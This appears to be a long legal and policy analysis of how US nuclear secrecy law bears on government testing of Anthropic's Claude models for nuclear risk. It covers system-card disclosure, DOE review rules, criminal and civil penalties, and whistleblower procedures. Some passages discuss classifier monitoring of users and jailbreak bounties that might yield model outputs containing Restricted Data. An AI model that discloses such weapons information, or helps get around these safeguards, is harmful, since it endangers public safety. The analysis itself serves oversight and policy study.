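Anthropic's case for the classifier does not depend on Claude knowing secrets. The company's stated concern is "dangerous technical knowledge", and much of what a weapons program needs is ordinary, unclassified engineering. A classifier can also identify a user who is trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless, and the company can then review the conversation. Khlaaf's objection therefore counts against any claim that the classifier protects classified information. It is a weaker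 objection to monitoring, whose value depends mainly on how often the flags are right and what Anthropic does about them.

### Review before publication

Under section 1045.125(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who generates or possesses possible Restricted Data must get a DOE review before publishing it, including in a system card. Only the Director of the Office of Classification or another authorized DOE official can do the review.

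The nuclear section of Anthropic's 2025 card would hardly need such a review, because it is a single paragraph stating that the partnership exists, that the company does not publish the results and that NNSA shares little detail. An extract from a conversation about weapon design would need one, as would a list of the technical questions that a model answered correctly. An overall score is a less clear case. Without seeing the guides that define Restricted Data, the company would have to decide whether the score could contain any.

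Section 1045.125(b) sets no deadline for the review. A developer that wants to publish a detailed nuclear section on the day it releases a model would have to submit a draft while its staff were still testing. Leaving out the details avoids the delay, so the rule gives companies a reason to publish less about nuclear risk than about biology, where no equivalent office has to approve the text.

Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons thresholds in its September 2026 card cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the card's table of contents lists no nuclear section. Anthropic may have left the subject out because of the review rule, or because it considers biological weapons the greater danger.

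The review can also reveal information. If DOE asks a company to delete one sentence from a transcript, the company learns that the sentence is sensitive and may guess that it is true. DOE can reduce this risk by asking for broader deletions, but this also withholds harmless text from the public.

Part 1045 is also easier to enforce against some companies than others. Breaches of its procedures, other than misclassification, "may be grounds for administrative sanctions". Anthropic could lose its facility clearance and government work. A developer with neither would risk little under Part 1045 itself, although the criminal law on disclosure could still apply.

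### Whether outsiders can check the results

Outsiders can check unpublished results if the developer has them and agrees to share them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's analysis of a different risk, automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on unpublished evidence.

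Anthropic could not arrange the same review for nuclear risk because it does not have the evidence. The company wrote in 2025 that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, and NNSA gave it only summaries. A reviewer would need NNSA's permission, a suitable clearance and a need-to-know to see the transcripts and grades. Because Anthropic relied on NNSA, the agency's stop-work orders in 2026 may also have left the company without any nuclear evaluation, unless it had since started one.

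People without access can study what developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. This method can show that a nuclear result is missing, but not what the result was.

Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies that had disclosed very little about how they test the most capable models. This kind of lawsuit might produce unclassified records about procedures, such as who approves a test, but it is much less likely to produce test transcripts, because DOE decides which parts of a record are Restricted Data and withholds them.

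In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects to accepting the consequential outputs of AI systems entirely on "institutional faith". The public has little else to go on when judging NNSA's tests of Claude, but Anthropic and NNSA could disclose more without releasing secrets. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the classifier flags and how many of those flags its staff confirm, since both figures describe its own product. NNSA could publish the number of questions it asked and an overall score.

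Inviting the public to attack the nuclear safeguards would be harder. Anthropic pays substantial rewards to people who find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. To claim a reward, someone who succeeded on a nuclear question would have to send Anthropic a transcript that might contain Restricted Data.

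## What the law forbids, and whom it binds

Someone who sends Anthropic a transcript containing Restricted Data, hoping for a jailbreak reward, discloses a nuclear secret to a company whose staff may have no right to see it. Whether this is a crime depends on what the sender knew and intended and, for one offense, on whom the sender has worked for. No single statute makes every unauthorized disclosure of protected government information a crime (Mulligan and Elsea, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, 2023). The Atomic Energy Act sets out offenses specific to Restricted Data, but prosecutors can also use more general laws.

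### The offenses in the Atomic Energy Act

| Section of Title 42 | Act | State of mind | People covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating or disclosing Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Anyone | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b) | Same | Reason to believe the data will be used in either way | Anyone | Ten years and $50,000 |
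| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Same intent as 2274(a) | Anyone | Life and $100,000 |
| 2276 | Removing, concealing, altering or destroying certain items that contain it | Same intent as 2274(a) | Anyone | Life and $20,000 |
| 2277 | Communicating it to an unauthorized person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | Current and former government personnel, contractors, licensees and their employees | $12,500, no prison |

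Section 2274 of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers a person who finds a secret by accident as well as one who holds a clearance. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. The fines in the table come from the Act, but for offenses that carry prison terms, the general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual.

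Section 2276 is narrower than its nickname, "tampering", suggests. It applies only to items used in producing special nuclear material or in atomic energy research, and the research must be conducted or funded by the government or involve special nuclear material. A test transcript at a weapons laboratory might qualify, but a company's log of an ordinary chat probably would not.

The FBI investigates suspected violations, and under section 2271 of the U.S. Code only the Attorney General can bring a case. DOE cannot prosecute, but it can take administrative action without waiting for the Justice Department. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276. The ten-year limit does not cover section 2277, so the usual federal limit of five years applies there.

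### Section 2277 and the well-meaning whistleblower

A person can violate section 2277 without intending to injure the United States or believing that harm will follow. Suppose a tester at a weapons laboratory thinks that NNSA is ignoring a model's dangerous answer and gives the transcript to a reporter. The tester has committed the offense if they had reason to believe that the transcript contained Restricted Data and that the reporter was not authorized to receive it. A sincere wish to protect the public would be a strong defense to a charge under section 2274(a), but it is irrelevant under section 2277.

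The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500, which Congress raised from $2,500 in 1999. Because the offense carries no prison term, it is an infraction, a grade below a misdemeanor. The greater danger for the tester is that the same act might also violate section 2274(b), which carries up to ten years in prison.

That provision does not require a wish to cause harm either. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who gives weapon design information to a newspaper has reason to believe that foreign governments will read it and benefit. The tester could reply that the statute's phrase "will be utilized" means more than a possibility, and that a responsible reporter would leave out the technical details. Judge Warren's ruling against *The Progressive* would help the prosecutor, because he largely inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. But he was deciding whether to stop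 a publication, and a criminal jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

None of these offenses has an exception for reports made in the public interest. Under section 2277, whether a disclosure is lawful depends on whether the recipient is authorized, so it can be lawful to give a transcript to one official but not to another. The Code of Federal Regulations bans classifying information to conceal a violation of law, but that ban does not permit an employee who discovers such an abuse to publish the information.

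### The Espionage Act

Section 2279 of the U.S. Code leaves other applicable laws in force alongside the Atomic Energy Act's offenses. The most important is the Espionage Act of 1917. Its main provision on leaks, 18 U.S.C. 793, covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is nuclear. A person who willfully gives such information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. If the information is intangible, such as something said in conversation, prosecutors must also prove that the person had reason to believe it "could be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. This is easier to prove than reason to believe that it "will" be used that way, which section 2274(b) requires.

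Courts have not accepted a leaker's good motives as a defense. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, mailed a news organization one classified report about Russian attempts to hack US election systems. She pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act and was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison. Her document was not about nuclear weapons, but a laboratory employee who gave the press a single transcript could face the same charge, and with it a much heavier penalty than the small fine in section 2277.

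The Espionage Act is harder to apply to a model's answers if they are new, because courts have generally required that the government was keeping the information secret. An answer that repeats an entry in a classification guide would meet that requirement, but it is hard to see how an idea new to DOE could.

### How prosecutors have used these laws

The best-known convictions for communicating Restricted Data involve people who thought they were dealing with a foreign government. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Restricted Data to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official and received a five-year prison sentence in 2015. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, tried to sell information about submarine reactors to what he believed was a foreign government. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data, and in 2022 a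 judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

Neither man resembles an employee worried about AI safety. No well-known prosecution rests on section 2277 alone, and no known prosecution concerns an AI model's output. The cases show that the government uses the Atomic Energy Act against people who try to help foreign states, but they are little help in predicting how it would treat a disclosure made to warn the public.

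### Whether a testing agreement makes a company a contractor

Some AI developers let the government test their models without being paid. Whether such a company is a "contractor" depends on which legal provision applies.

| Provision | Wording | Does a voluntary agreement with NNSA bring the company in? |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2274 to 2276 | "Whoever" | Makes no difference, as everyone is covered |
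| Section 2277 | "Contractor" of DOE or of any federal agency | Uncertain |
| Section 2282b and Part 824 (civil penalties) | Anyone with a "contract or agreement" with DOE | Probably |
| Part 1045 (classification rules) | "Contractor", including a party to an "other agreement" | Probably, though many of its duties apply to private parties anyway |

Section 2277 is the hardest to interpret because it does not define "contractor". The government could point out that an agreement in which each side makes promises is a contract, even if neither side pays the other. It could also cite the broad definition in Part 1045, but DOE wrote that definition only for that part. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

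The history of the statute also favors the company. In 1999 Congress created the civil penalty for anyone with a "contract or agreement". In the next section of the same law, it raised the fine in section 2277 but left the word "contractor" there unchanged. If an agreement were always enough to make someone a contractor, the words "or agreement" in the civil provision would have been unnecessary.

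Section 2277 may cover the largest developers' employees whatever the terms of their companies' arrangements with NNSA. It applies to employees of a contractor of any agency, and its wording does not require the contract to concern nuclear weapons. It would cover employees of a company that sells software to the Department of Agriculture, for example. Anthropic's employees are therefore probably covered because of the company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. They would still be covered if Anthropic stopped working for the government, because the section also applies to people who were contractors' employees in the past.

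The offense, as written in the U.S. Code, does not require that the person obtained the data through government work. A court might still be reluctant to apply it to an employee who never saw government information.

### Civil penalties and court orders

Companies face separate fines under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005), known as Part 824. DOE can fine a company up to $187,668 for each violation of DOE's rules on protecting classified information. The company is liable for its employees' violations, but DOE cannot impose these fines on individual employees.

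Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a classified transcript stayed on a company server for 30 days, the maximum fine would be about $5.6 million. DOE would also consider the company's culpability and ability to pay, and its enforcement policy favors companies that promptly report and correct their mistakes. A company can contest a fine before an administrative law judge, where DOE has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred.

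The text of Part 824 supports applying it to a testing agreement, but the Department of Energy (DOE) may have meant it only for ordinary contractors. When DOE announced the rule in 2005, it described the law as covering "DOE contractors and their subcontractors", and its enforcement policy uses similar words. The policy is expressly not a regulation, so the rule's broader wording should prevail. Part 824 would not apply to an agreement with the Commerce Department's testing center alone, because the other party must be DOE.

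A nonprofit evaluator might not have to pay the fines. Section 2282b of the U.S. Code limits a nonprofit's civil penalties in a fiscal year to the fees that DOE paid it that year, so the limit would be zero for an organization that tests models without payment. A for-profit developer has no such limit.

Section 1045.25 provides only administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal, for violations other than misclassification. But Part 824 adds civil penalties for violating Part 1045's protection requirements, so a company with a DOE agreement could be fined for a breach for which an individual would only be reprimanded. The Secretary of Energy can also order a company to correct conduct that puts classified information at risk, even if the company has broken no rule, and penalize it if it disobeys.

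Part 824 may expire. According to Foley & Lardner, DOE's withdrawn rule on expiry dates would have ended Part 824 after one year unless DOE extended it, and the companion proposal would do the same. If Part 824 lapsed, the statutory penalty would remain, but DOE would lose its established procedure for imposing it.

A company with no government ties can still face an injunction. Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who has violated, or is about to violate, the Atomic Energy Act or a regulation issued under it. The government relied on this power against *The Progressive*. It could also try to use the power to enforce the regulation that requires a DOE review before publishing possible Restricted Data. That requirement applies regardless of the publisher's intent, so a developer about to release a detailed nuclear evaluation could face a court order without having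 committed a crime, though it could raise a First Amendment defense.

### Clearances and nondisclosure agreements

Most people who break the rules are more likely to lose their clearance than to go to prison. DOE can suspend or revoke a clearance without a conviction, and under its procedures it resolves doubts in favor of national security. A weapons scientist who loses a clearance usually can't continue the work. A company employee might keep a job but could no longer take part in classified tests.

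People who receive access to classified information also sign a nondisclosure agreement, normally the government form SF 312. They promise to verify that a recipient is authorized before giving them classified information, and to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified. The promise covers unmarked and spoken information and continues after they leave the job. If they break it, the government can seek a court order against disclosure and claim any money they earned from the disclosure.

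SF 312 explicitly preserves employees' existing rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. This provision is the closest any of these instruments comes to a public-interest exception, and it does not cover disclosures to the press.

A developer can waive its own confidentiality agreement, which protects its business information, but it cannot waive the rules on Restricted Data. An employer's permission to share a transcript containing Restricted Data would therefore not make the disclosure lawful. An employee who breaks a company agreement by revealing an unclassified test score may be fired or sued without having violated any secrecy law.

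### Disclosure and mishandling

Disclosure means information reaches the wrong person. Mishandling means someone keeps, moves or stores it improperly, which can be an offense even if nobody else reads it.

A cleared employee who copies a classified transcript to a company laptop has not communicated it to anyone, so sections 2274 and 2277 would not ordinarily apply. Section 2276 covers removing Restricted Data, but only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Espionage Act is a more likely basis for charges, because it also punishes people who willfully keep national defense documents without authorization. Another law, 18 U.S.C. 1924, provides up to five years in prison for government employees, contractors and consultants who knowingly remove classified documents and intend to keep them somewhere unauthorized.

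Posting the transcript in a company chat channel is worse, because it exposes the secret to every uncleared member. The lack of a classification marking would not be a complete defense for the person who posted it, since section 2277 requires only reason to believe that the data was Restricted Data, and the transcript's origin in a classified weapons test is such a reason. The company could also face civil liability for an unmarked transcript, because Part 824 requires markings for documents containing National Security Information but not for Restricted Data.

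Carelessness can be a crime in one situation, when someone entrusted with a national defense document lets it leave its proper place through gross negligence. The Espionage Act provision that makes this an offense also punishes a person who knows that such a document has been improperly removed and fails to report it promptly to a superior. An employee who finds a classified transcript on a laptop and deletes it without reporting it may therefore commit a crime, even if the transcript got there by mistake.

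The possible charges differ widely in severity, as the case of Wen Ho Lee shows. Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied nuclear weapons files from a classified system to an unclassified network and portable tapes. In 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, some under sections 2275 and 2276, which carry life sentences and require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. He spent about nine months in jail awaiting trial. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and the government dropped the rest. The judge apologized to him for how the government had held him.

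Many of the files Lee copied were marked "Protect as Restricted Data" at the time. The laboratory used this marking for large amounts of computer output that nobody had reviewed in detail, and officials gave many of the files a higher classification only later. Unreviewed transcripts from an AI test would be in a similar position. Lee's case suggests that prosecutors may treat copying such material as a serious crime but can struggle to prove the intent required for the most serious charges.

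### Four people and one answer

Suppose that a model states X during a classified NNSA test, and that X is Restricted Data.

The law applies most clearly to the laboratory scientist who ran the test, because section 2277 covers employees of the contractor that runs the laboratory. The scientist would violate that section by telling an uncleared friend at the developer that X is correct, even if the friend had already seen X, because the confirmation itself conveys Restricted Data. The scientist could lose their clearance and career, and the contractor could face a civil penalty and a cut in its fees.

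A cleared employee of the developer might learn about X through NNSA's feedback and tell an uncleared colleague so that the colleague can block it. This is meant to make the model safer, but the colleague is still not authorized to receive X. The employee's legal position is much like the scientist's if the company counts as a contractor, which is likely if it has a facility clearance. The company could also face civil penalties if it has an agreement with DOE.

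The uncleared engineer at the same company may come across X in an ordinary chat log. Without access to classification guides, the engineer probably has no specific reason to believe that X is Restricted Data, and in that case forwarding it to a colleague would not be an offense under section 2277. A specific warning from NNSA would change the legal position of both the engineer and the company. Because knowing less gives the engineer some legal protection, staff have a reason not to investigate worrying answers, even if the company wants them to.

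Section 2277 covers many outside evaluators and journalists. It applies to former members of the armed forces and former employees of any federal agency, so read literally it includes a reporter who once served in the Army. It also applies to "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" Restricted Data, and the repeated "whoever" suggests that this part covers people with no government connection. A journalist might conspire by arranging for a tester to send transcripts, but not merely by receiving an unexpected envelope.

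Publishing X could expose either of them to section 2274(b) or the Espionage Act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government has brought civil and criminal actions against recipients of leaks, often the press, and that these cases raise distinct First Amendment concerns. In June 2024, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. His plea ended the case before any appeals court could decide whether the Constitution allows the government to punish a publisher for this.

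## How to raise a concern without mishandling classified information

A tester can lawfully take a classified transcript to DOE's Inspector General, who investigates wrongdoing in the department's programs, but only by following the right steps in the right order. Giving the same transcript to a reporter may be a crime. This is a general description of the rules, not legal advice, and anyone with a real concern should get legal advice on their own situation before disclosing anything.

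### Stating the concern without the secret

A person who can state the concern without revealing sensitive content may be able to raise it with supervisors, company executives and lawyers. Otherwise, they may tell only people with the right clearance and a need-to-know.

Many concerns about an AI test involve what people did with a result. For example, the statement "The result did not reach those who approved the release" contains no weapons data, but an investigator can act on it by finding out who received the result and when. An investigator with a clearance can read the result later on an approved system.

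| Concern | Wording that leaves out the content | Wording that may disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers never saw a result | "The result did not reach those who approved the release." | "They approved the release without knowing that the model had solved step S." |
| A published statement may be wrong | "Someone cleared to see the results should check the nuclear section." | "The card says the model fails at step S, but it succeeded." |
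| The test was too short | "The testers got the final model too late to finish the agreed plan." | "We never tested topics A and B." |
| A file is in the wrong place | "A test file may be on an unapproved system. I can show a security officer where." | "The file with the value of property P is in the team's shared folder." |

Each sentence in the right-hand column adds a detail the recipient does not need. For example, describing a misplaced file lets curious colleagues know what they would find in it.

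A carefully worded concern can still reveal a secret by association. Suppose an employee writes that a result on component Q "never reached the safeguards team", and a week later the company blocks questions about Q. Someone who knew both facts could conclude that the model had revealed something real about Q. The employee may not notice the problem, because people who work with classified information every day can forget which facts are public.

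A person with access to Restricted Data must get a classification review before sending any text that might contain it, even if they tried to leave it out. The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification*, a brochure for newly cleared staff, explains that a derivative classifier in the employee's own office can review a document that is not for public release. At UCOR, a DOE contractor, staff must also submit existing unmarked documents for review if they believe the documents may contain classified information, such as an old email found while gathering evidence.

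Until the review, the draft is a working paper under the Code of Federal Regulations, so the writer may have to start even a one-paragraph memo on a computer approved for classified work. A home laptop, a phone's notes app and a commercial chatbot are unsuitable.

If the classifier finds that the memo contains nothing classified or otherwise controlled, the employee can send it to a manager or a lawyer. Publishing it would still require DOE's separate review for public release.

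When a memo criticizes local managers, the local classifier who reviews it may report to one of them. DOE's whistleblower procedure avoids this problem by sending the review through the Inspector General.

### The Part 1044 procedure

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001), or Part 1044, explains how to report wrongdoing when the evidence is classified or Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. DOE wrote it for its own employees and its contractors' employees who work on the department's defense activities. It is uncertain whether testing a company's AI model counts as such work.

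Part 1044 has changed little since 2001. DOE amended the review steps in 2006 to update office names, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Do you have to submit the documents for classification review* (2014) shows. A December 2025 copy of *What are the purpose and scope of this part?* (2001), from the same code, shows that Part 1044 was still in force. That month, Congress moved the underlying statute to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, where it is now section 6242, *Whistleblower protection program*. Older copies of Part 1044 cite the outdated section number but list the same recipients as the current statute. DOE did not include Part 1044 among the regulations to which it proposed adding expiry dates in 2026.

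The procedure covers information that the employee reasonably believes to be "direct and specific evidence" of one of the following:

- a violation of law or federal regulation;
- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a false statement to Congress on an issue of material fact.

Danger to the public is not on this list. The Department of Energy's *Where can I report wrongdoing?*, a page for federal employees, lists "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as something they can report. A tester who believes only that a model is dangerous would have to connect the danger to a broken rule or to gross mismanagement. This could be difficult, since a company may be free to release a model that worries the testers.

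The employee should contact the Inspector General first. Under section 6242, employees have a responsibility to get the Inspector General's help and guidance before making a disclosure, even if they intend to go to Congress or the FBI. The first message should contain nothing classified. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *IG Hotline* accepts classified complaints, but its published phone numbers, email address and web form are only for unclassified ones. The employee can call, explain that the complaint involves classified information, and ask for a secure way to deliver it. Inspector General staff at 11 locations also take allegations in person.

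The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Hotline Overview* asks for dates, the people and program involved, possible witnesses, and the type and location of supporting documents. The employee can therefore make a useful complaint by saying where a transcript is stored, without copying it.

The Inspector General then arranges a classification review. The employee must submit every document that has a classification or control marking, and every unmarked document produced in a classified or controlled subject area. A broad reading of this rule would cover any memo about a nuclear-risk test of a model, even one that only described who attended a meeting. The Inspector General forwards each document to the Office of Classification, which determines whether the information is properly classified, is controlled, or can be released to the public.

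An employee who wants to disclose information orally instead of handing over documents must describe in detail what they plan to disclose. The Inspector General may ask for this description in writing, and then gets advice from the Office of Classification on whether the information is classified and how to protect it. Both offices must protect the employee's identity as far as the law allows.

Before disclosing anything, the employee has to verify that the recipient may have it. The Inspector General helps with this and checks the recipient's clearance with DOE's security officials. The recipient must also have a need-to-know and any special authorization the information requires, such as access to weapon data or to particular intelligence programs.

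The employee must use approved equipment, including computers, copiers, storage and devices for destroying documents. They must mark the documents correctly and share them only by secure means, such as a secure telephone or the proper classified mailing address. Part 1044 does not allow them to keep a private copy in case someone destroys the original. This is probably the most tempting mistake, and a witness who mishandles the evidence could become a suspect.

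Some of the handling rules may depend on the site. The Department of Energy (DOE) order *Safeguards and Security Program*, from August 2026, replaced eight older security orders and relies more on security plans for individual sites. Contractors must still follow the older requirements until DOE changes their contracts. Laboratory employees should therefore ask which rules apply at their laboratory.

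Part 1044 sets no deadline for the Inspector General or the Office of Classification, and an investigation can take longer than an AI company might need to release a new model. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) spent from November 2022 to June 2023 inspecting an allegation that someone had disclosed classified information in an unclassified NNSA teleconference. It did not substantiate the allegation, but it recommended three improvements to how staff report security incidents, and managers agreed to them.

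### Lawful recipients

Under section 6242 of the U.S. Code, the employee can make a protected disclosure to:

- a member of a congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the part of the government that the information concerns;
- a member of that committee's staff who has the appropriate clearance;
- the Inspector General of DOE;
- the FBI;
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy has designated to receive that type of information.

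A tester's own senator therefore qualifies only if they sit on the right committee. For NNSA, the most likely choices are the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which also receive an annual report on investigations of reprisals under this program.

The statute requires a clearance for committee staff but not for members. Part 1044 is less clear. Under Part 1044, employees may disclose information only to "personnel who possess the appropriate clearance", but members of Congress have access because of the office they hold and do not go through the clearance process. The Inspector General can advise on how to deliver information to a member. Staff need the right kind of clearance, so an aide with a Top Secret clearance for intelligence work may still be unable to receive Secret Restricted Data.

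The statute does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, so the center's staff could receive classified details about a problem with an AI test under this procedure only if the Secretary had designated the center. It is unclear which parts of the government the Secretary has designated.

Federal employees can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles complaints from federal whistleblowers. An NNSA official could use this route, but a scientist employed by the contractor that runs a weapons laboratory is not a federal employee. The official would still have to arrange secure delivery of anything classified.

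### Company and laboratory channels

Most people will want to tell someone nearby before they call an investigator, and this is often the quickest way to correct a mistake. At a weapons laboratory, the line manager and the NNSA staff responsible for the test may be able to hear the classified details, but only if they have a clearance and a need-to-know. A senior manager from another program may not qualify. The laboratory's security office handles misplaced files, and its classification officer handles questions about what is classified. The human resources department or ethics hotline can take an unclassified version of the concern.

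A company with a facility clearance must have a facility security officer, who manages how it protects classified information. An employee can ask this officer to arrange a secure conversation or deal with a file on the wrong system. But the officer works for the company, and the job does not include deciding whether a model is safe to release.

A company hotline is not on Part 1044's list of recipients. It could receive classified details only if the person taking the report had the right clearance and a need-to-know, and the phone line or computer system was approved for the information. An ordinary web form or outside answering service would not meet these conditions. The conditions apply even if company policy encourages staff to report "anything", and even if the recipient is a chief executive or board member who lacks access. The employee can instead report that they have a concern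 about how the company handled a test result and need to discuss it with someone cleared.

Part 1044 doesn't list private lawyers either. Attorney-client privilege protects many conversations from later disclosure, but it does not authorize a lawyer to receive classified information. Even a lawyer who holds a clearance needs the government to accept that they have a need-to-know. A lawyer can still advise on the rules and on unclassified facts, such as the employee's job, the dates and the steps taken so far. If a lawyer cannot give useful advice without the classified facts, the employee should ask the Inspector General before the meeting whether the government can authorize the lawyer to receive them, although Part 1044 gives the employee no right to that authorization.

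Employees of AI companies also have less assurance of confidentiality when they use the Inspector General's hotline. DOE's federal employees get it automatically, and the DOE Office of Inspector General does the same for employees of contractors that manage DOE facilities. Everyone else has to ask, and the office decides case by case. Confidentiality covers the person's name but not the information they provide, so colleagues on a small testing team may guess who complained. An anonymous complaint hides the name from the investigators too, but they cannot ask follow-up questions.

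### When the secrecy is the problem

Part 1045 forbids officials from classifying a result to hide a failure. An employee who suspects this has happened can formally contest the classification but is not entitled to release the result. People without access have fewer options under the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides or answers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
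| Classification challenge (1045.110) | People with access to the type of information | The agency or the Director of the Office of Classification | First response within 60 days; appeal possible if there is none after 180 |
| Declassification proposal (1045.105) | Anyone | The head of the Director's parent office, jointly with the Defense Department for some military information | None |
| Question or comment on policy (1045.15) | Anyone | The Director | The Director aims to reply within 60 days |

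Anyone with access who believes that information is improperly classified is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and Part 1045 forbids retribution for doing so. The challenge can concern a document or an entry in a classification guide. Normally the employee starts with the agency, which can decide whether a classifier applied the guide correctly but must forward any challenge to the guide itself to the Director. A tester can also write directly to the Director at any time, which may be wiser when the agency's own conduct is in question.

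An employee who disagrees with the agency's answer can appeal to the Director, and then to the head of the Director's parent office. The agency's answer is due by day 60, but if it never comes, the employee has to wait until day 180 to appeal. Going to the Director from the start avoids this wait.

Under the Department of Energy's 2014 order, a challenger who suspects NNSA of hiding its own failure could get the information declassified only if NNSA agreed or the Deputy Secretary of Energy overruled it.

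A classification challenge decides only whether information should be secret. If officials ignored a warning about property P, the value of P may still be properly classified. The employee would then lose the challenge but could still have a good complaint to the Inspector General about the officials' conduct. It may be better to ask for less, for example that DOE keep the value of P in a classified addendum and release the dates when officials received the warning.

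A declassification proposal is a request for DOE to release information even if the original classification was correct. It must describe the information and may give reasons. People with access to classified information must send the proposal by secure means. The regulation does not impose this condition on the public, apparently because DOE assumes that outsiders have nothing secret to send. However, an uncleared employee of an AI company might. DOE applies the same criteria as when it first classifies information, so people can cite the benefit to public discussion in a proposal.

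Researchers outside the government could use this route to ask DOE to release overall scores from nuclear tests of AI models, if those scores are classified. They would not have to see the scores first, because DOE can consider declassifying a subject when there is enough public interest in it. But DOE has no deadline for considering a proposal.

The challenge procedure is less certain to remain in force than the whistleblower procedure. DOE's proposal to set expiry dates for regulations, still pending in July 2026 according to Foley & Lardner, covers Part 1045. If Part 1045 lapsed, employees could still take classified evidence to the Inspector General, but they would lose the challenge procedure's 60-day response and right of appeal.

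### A system card that seems to misstate a classified result

Suppose a cleared employee of an AI developer has read NNSA's result R in a secure room. The company's system card states that nuclear testing "raised no significant concerns", and the employee thinks R contradicts this.

The employee should not mark up the card or write in a company chat that the sentence is wrong, because either could reveal something about R to uncleared colleagues. The employee also should not copy R or summarize it from memory on an ordinary computer. The employee only needs to know where R is stored and who else has read it.

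If a classified result contradicts a sentence in the model's card, the first person for an employee to contact is a cleared manager who received the same results. The facility security officer can arrange a secure place for the two to compare the result with the card. If nobody suitable works at the company, the officer can help the employee contact the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). To raise the concern with uncleared staff, the employee can write a request for someone with access to check the card's whole nuclear section, and have a derivative classifier review the request before sending it. Naming the whole section avoids pointing to the sentence that the result contradicts.

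DOE's review of the card before publication is meant to find classified information, not errors. DOE could approve a false sentence because it contains nothing classified, so the company should not treat approval as proof that the sentence is true.

If the company refuses to act, the employee can call the Inspector General and ask for secure intake. How far the Inspector General could go is unclear, because the office investigates DOE's programs and operations, not everything a company publishes. The case would be stronger if NNSA had approved a statement it knew to be false. If the company had made the same claim in testimony to Congress, the employee might have evidence of a false statement to Congress, which Part 1044 covers. A misleading card alone would qualify only if it violated a law or involved another kind of wrongdoing listed in Part 1044.

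The rules also do not cover how to correct the card. Replacing "no significant concerns" with "some concerns" would reveal something about R, and even deleting the sentence might make readers suspicious. NNSA and the company would have to agree on wording that is true and unclassified, such as a statement that the company does not describe the results of nuclear-risk testing.

### An alarming answer on an ordinary company system

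An engineer with no security clearance finds a detailed answer about component Q while reading chat logs to investigate a software fault. The engineer cannot tell whether the answer is correct, classified or invented.

The engineer should stop there, because asking the model the same question again could produce a second copy of the answer, perhaps with more detail. Pasting the text into an email, a bug report or another AI model would spread it to systems that are hard to clean, and a screenshot would also create another copy. Instead, the engineer can send only the conversation's ID number and the time to the person responsible for security or nuclear safeguards, with a message such as "This conversation may need a nuclear review. Please do not forward its contents."

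Deleting the log before the company gets advice is unwise, because it may be the only record of what the model revealed and to whom. The company can limit access to the log and suspend any automatic deletion. It can also block detailed questions about Q immediately, because filtering a topic doesn't require knowing whether the model's answer was right.

A company that works with NNSA should ask its contact there how to submit the conversation securely. Other companies can write to the Director of the Office of Classification, who takes questions from anyone about DOE's classification policies and procedures. The letter should ask for instructions and leave out the model's answer. If the conversation suggests that the user is trying to build a weapon, the company should not wait for a reply, which can take up to 60 days. It can report the user to the FBI immediately and let the agents decide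 how to collect the text.

The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations on protecting and reviewing possible Restricted Data are hard to apply to the log. A commercial server is not approved for Secret information, and most AI companies probably have no derivative classifier. The regulation has no instructions for backups or the copy on the user's screen. It is also unclear how suspicious an answer must look before the rules apply, since an engineer without access to classification guides can't tell a secret from ordinary physics.

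DOE may not be able to reply plainly, because calling the model's answer Restricted Data would suggest that it was correct. So the engineer may never learn whether the report was useful.

### A warning that nobody answers

A scientist at a weapons laboratory finds that model M gives answer X, which the scientist considers dangerous. The developer plans to release M in ten days. The scientist reported X to the team leader on a classified system a week ago and has had no reply.

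NNSA may have told the developer without informing the scientist, who might have no need-to-know about the company's response, so the silence does not prove that anyone ignored the warning. The scientist should first use the classified system to ask the team leader and the responsible NNSA official whether the warning reached the person who decides what to tell the developer. The scientist should include the release date and request a written answer.

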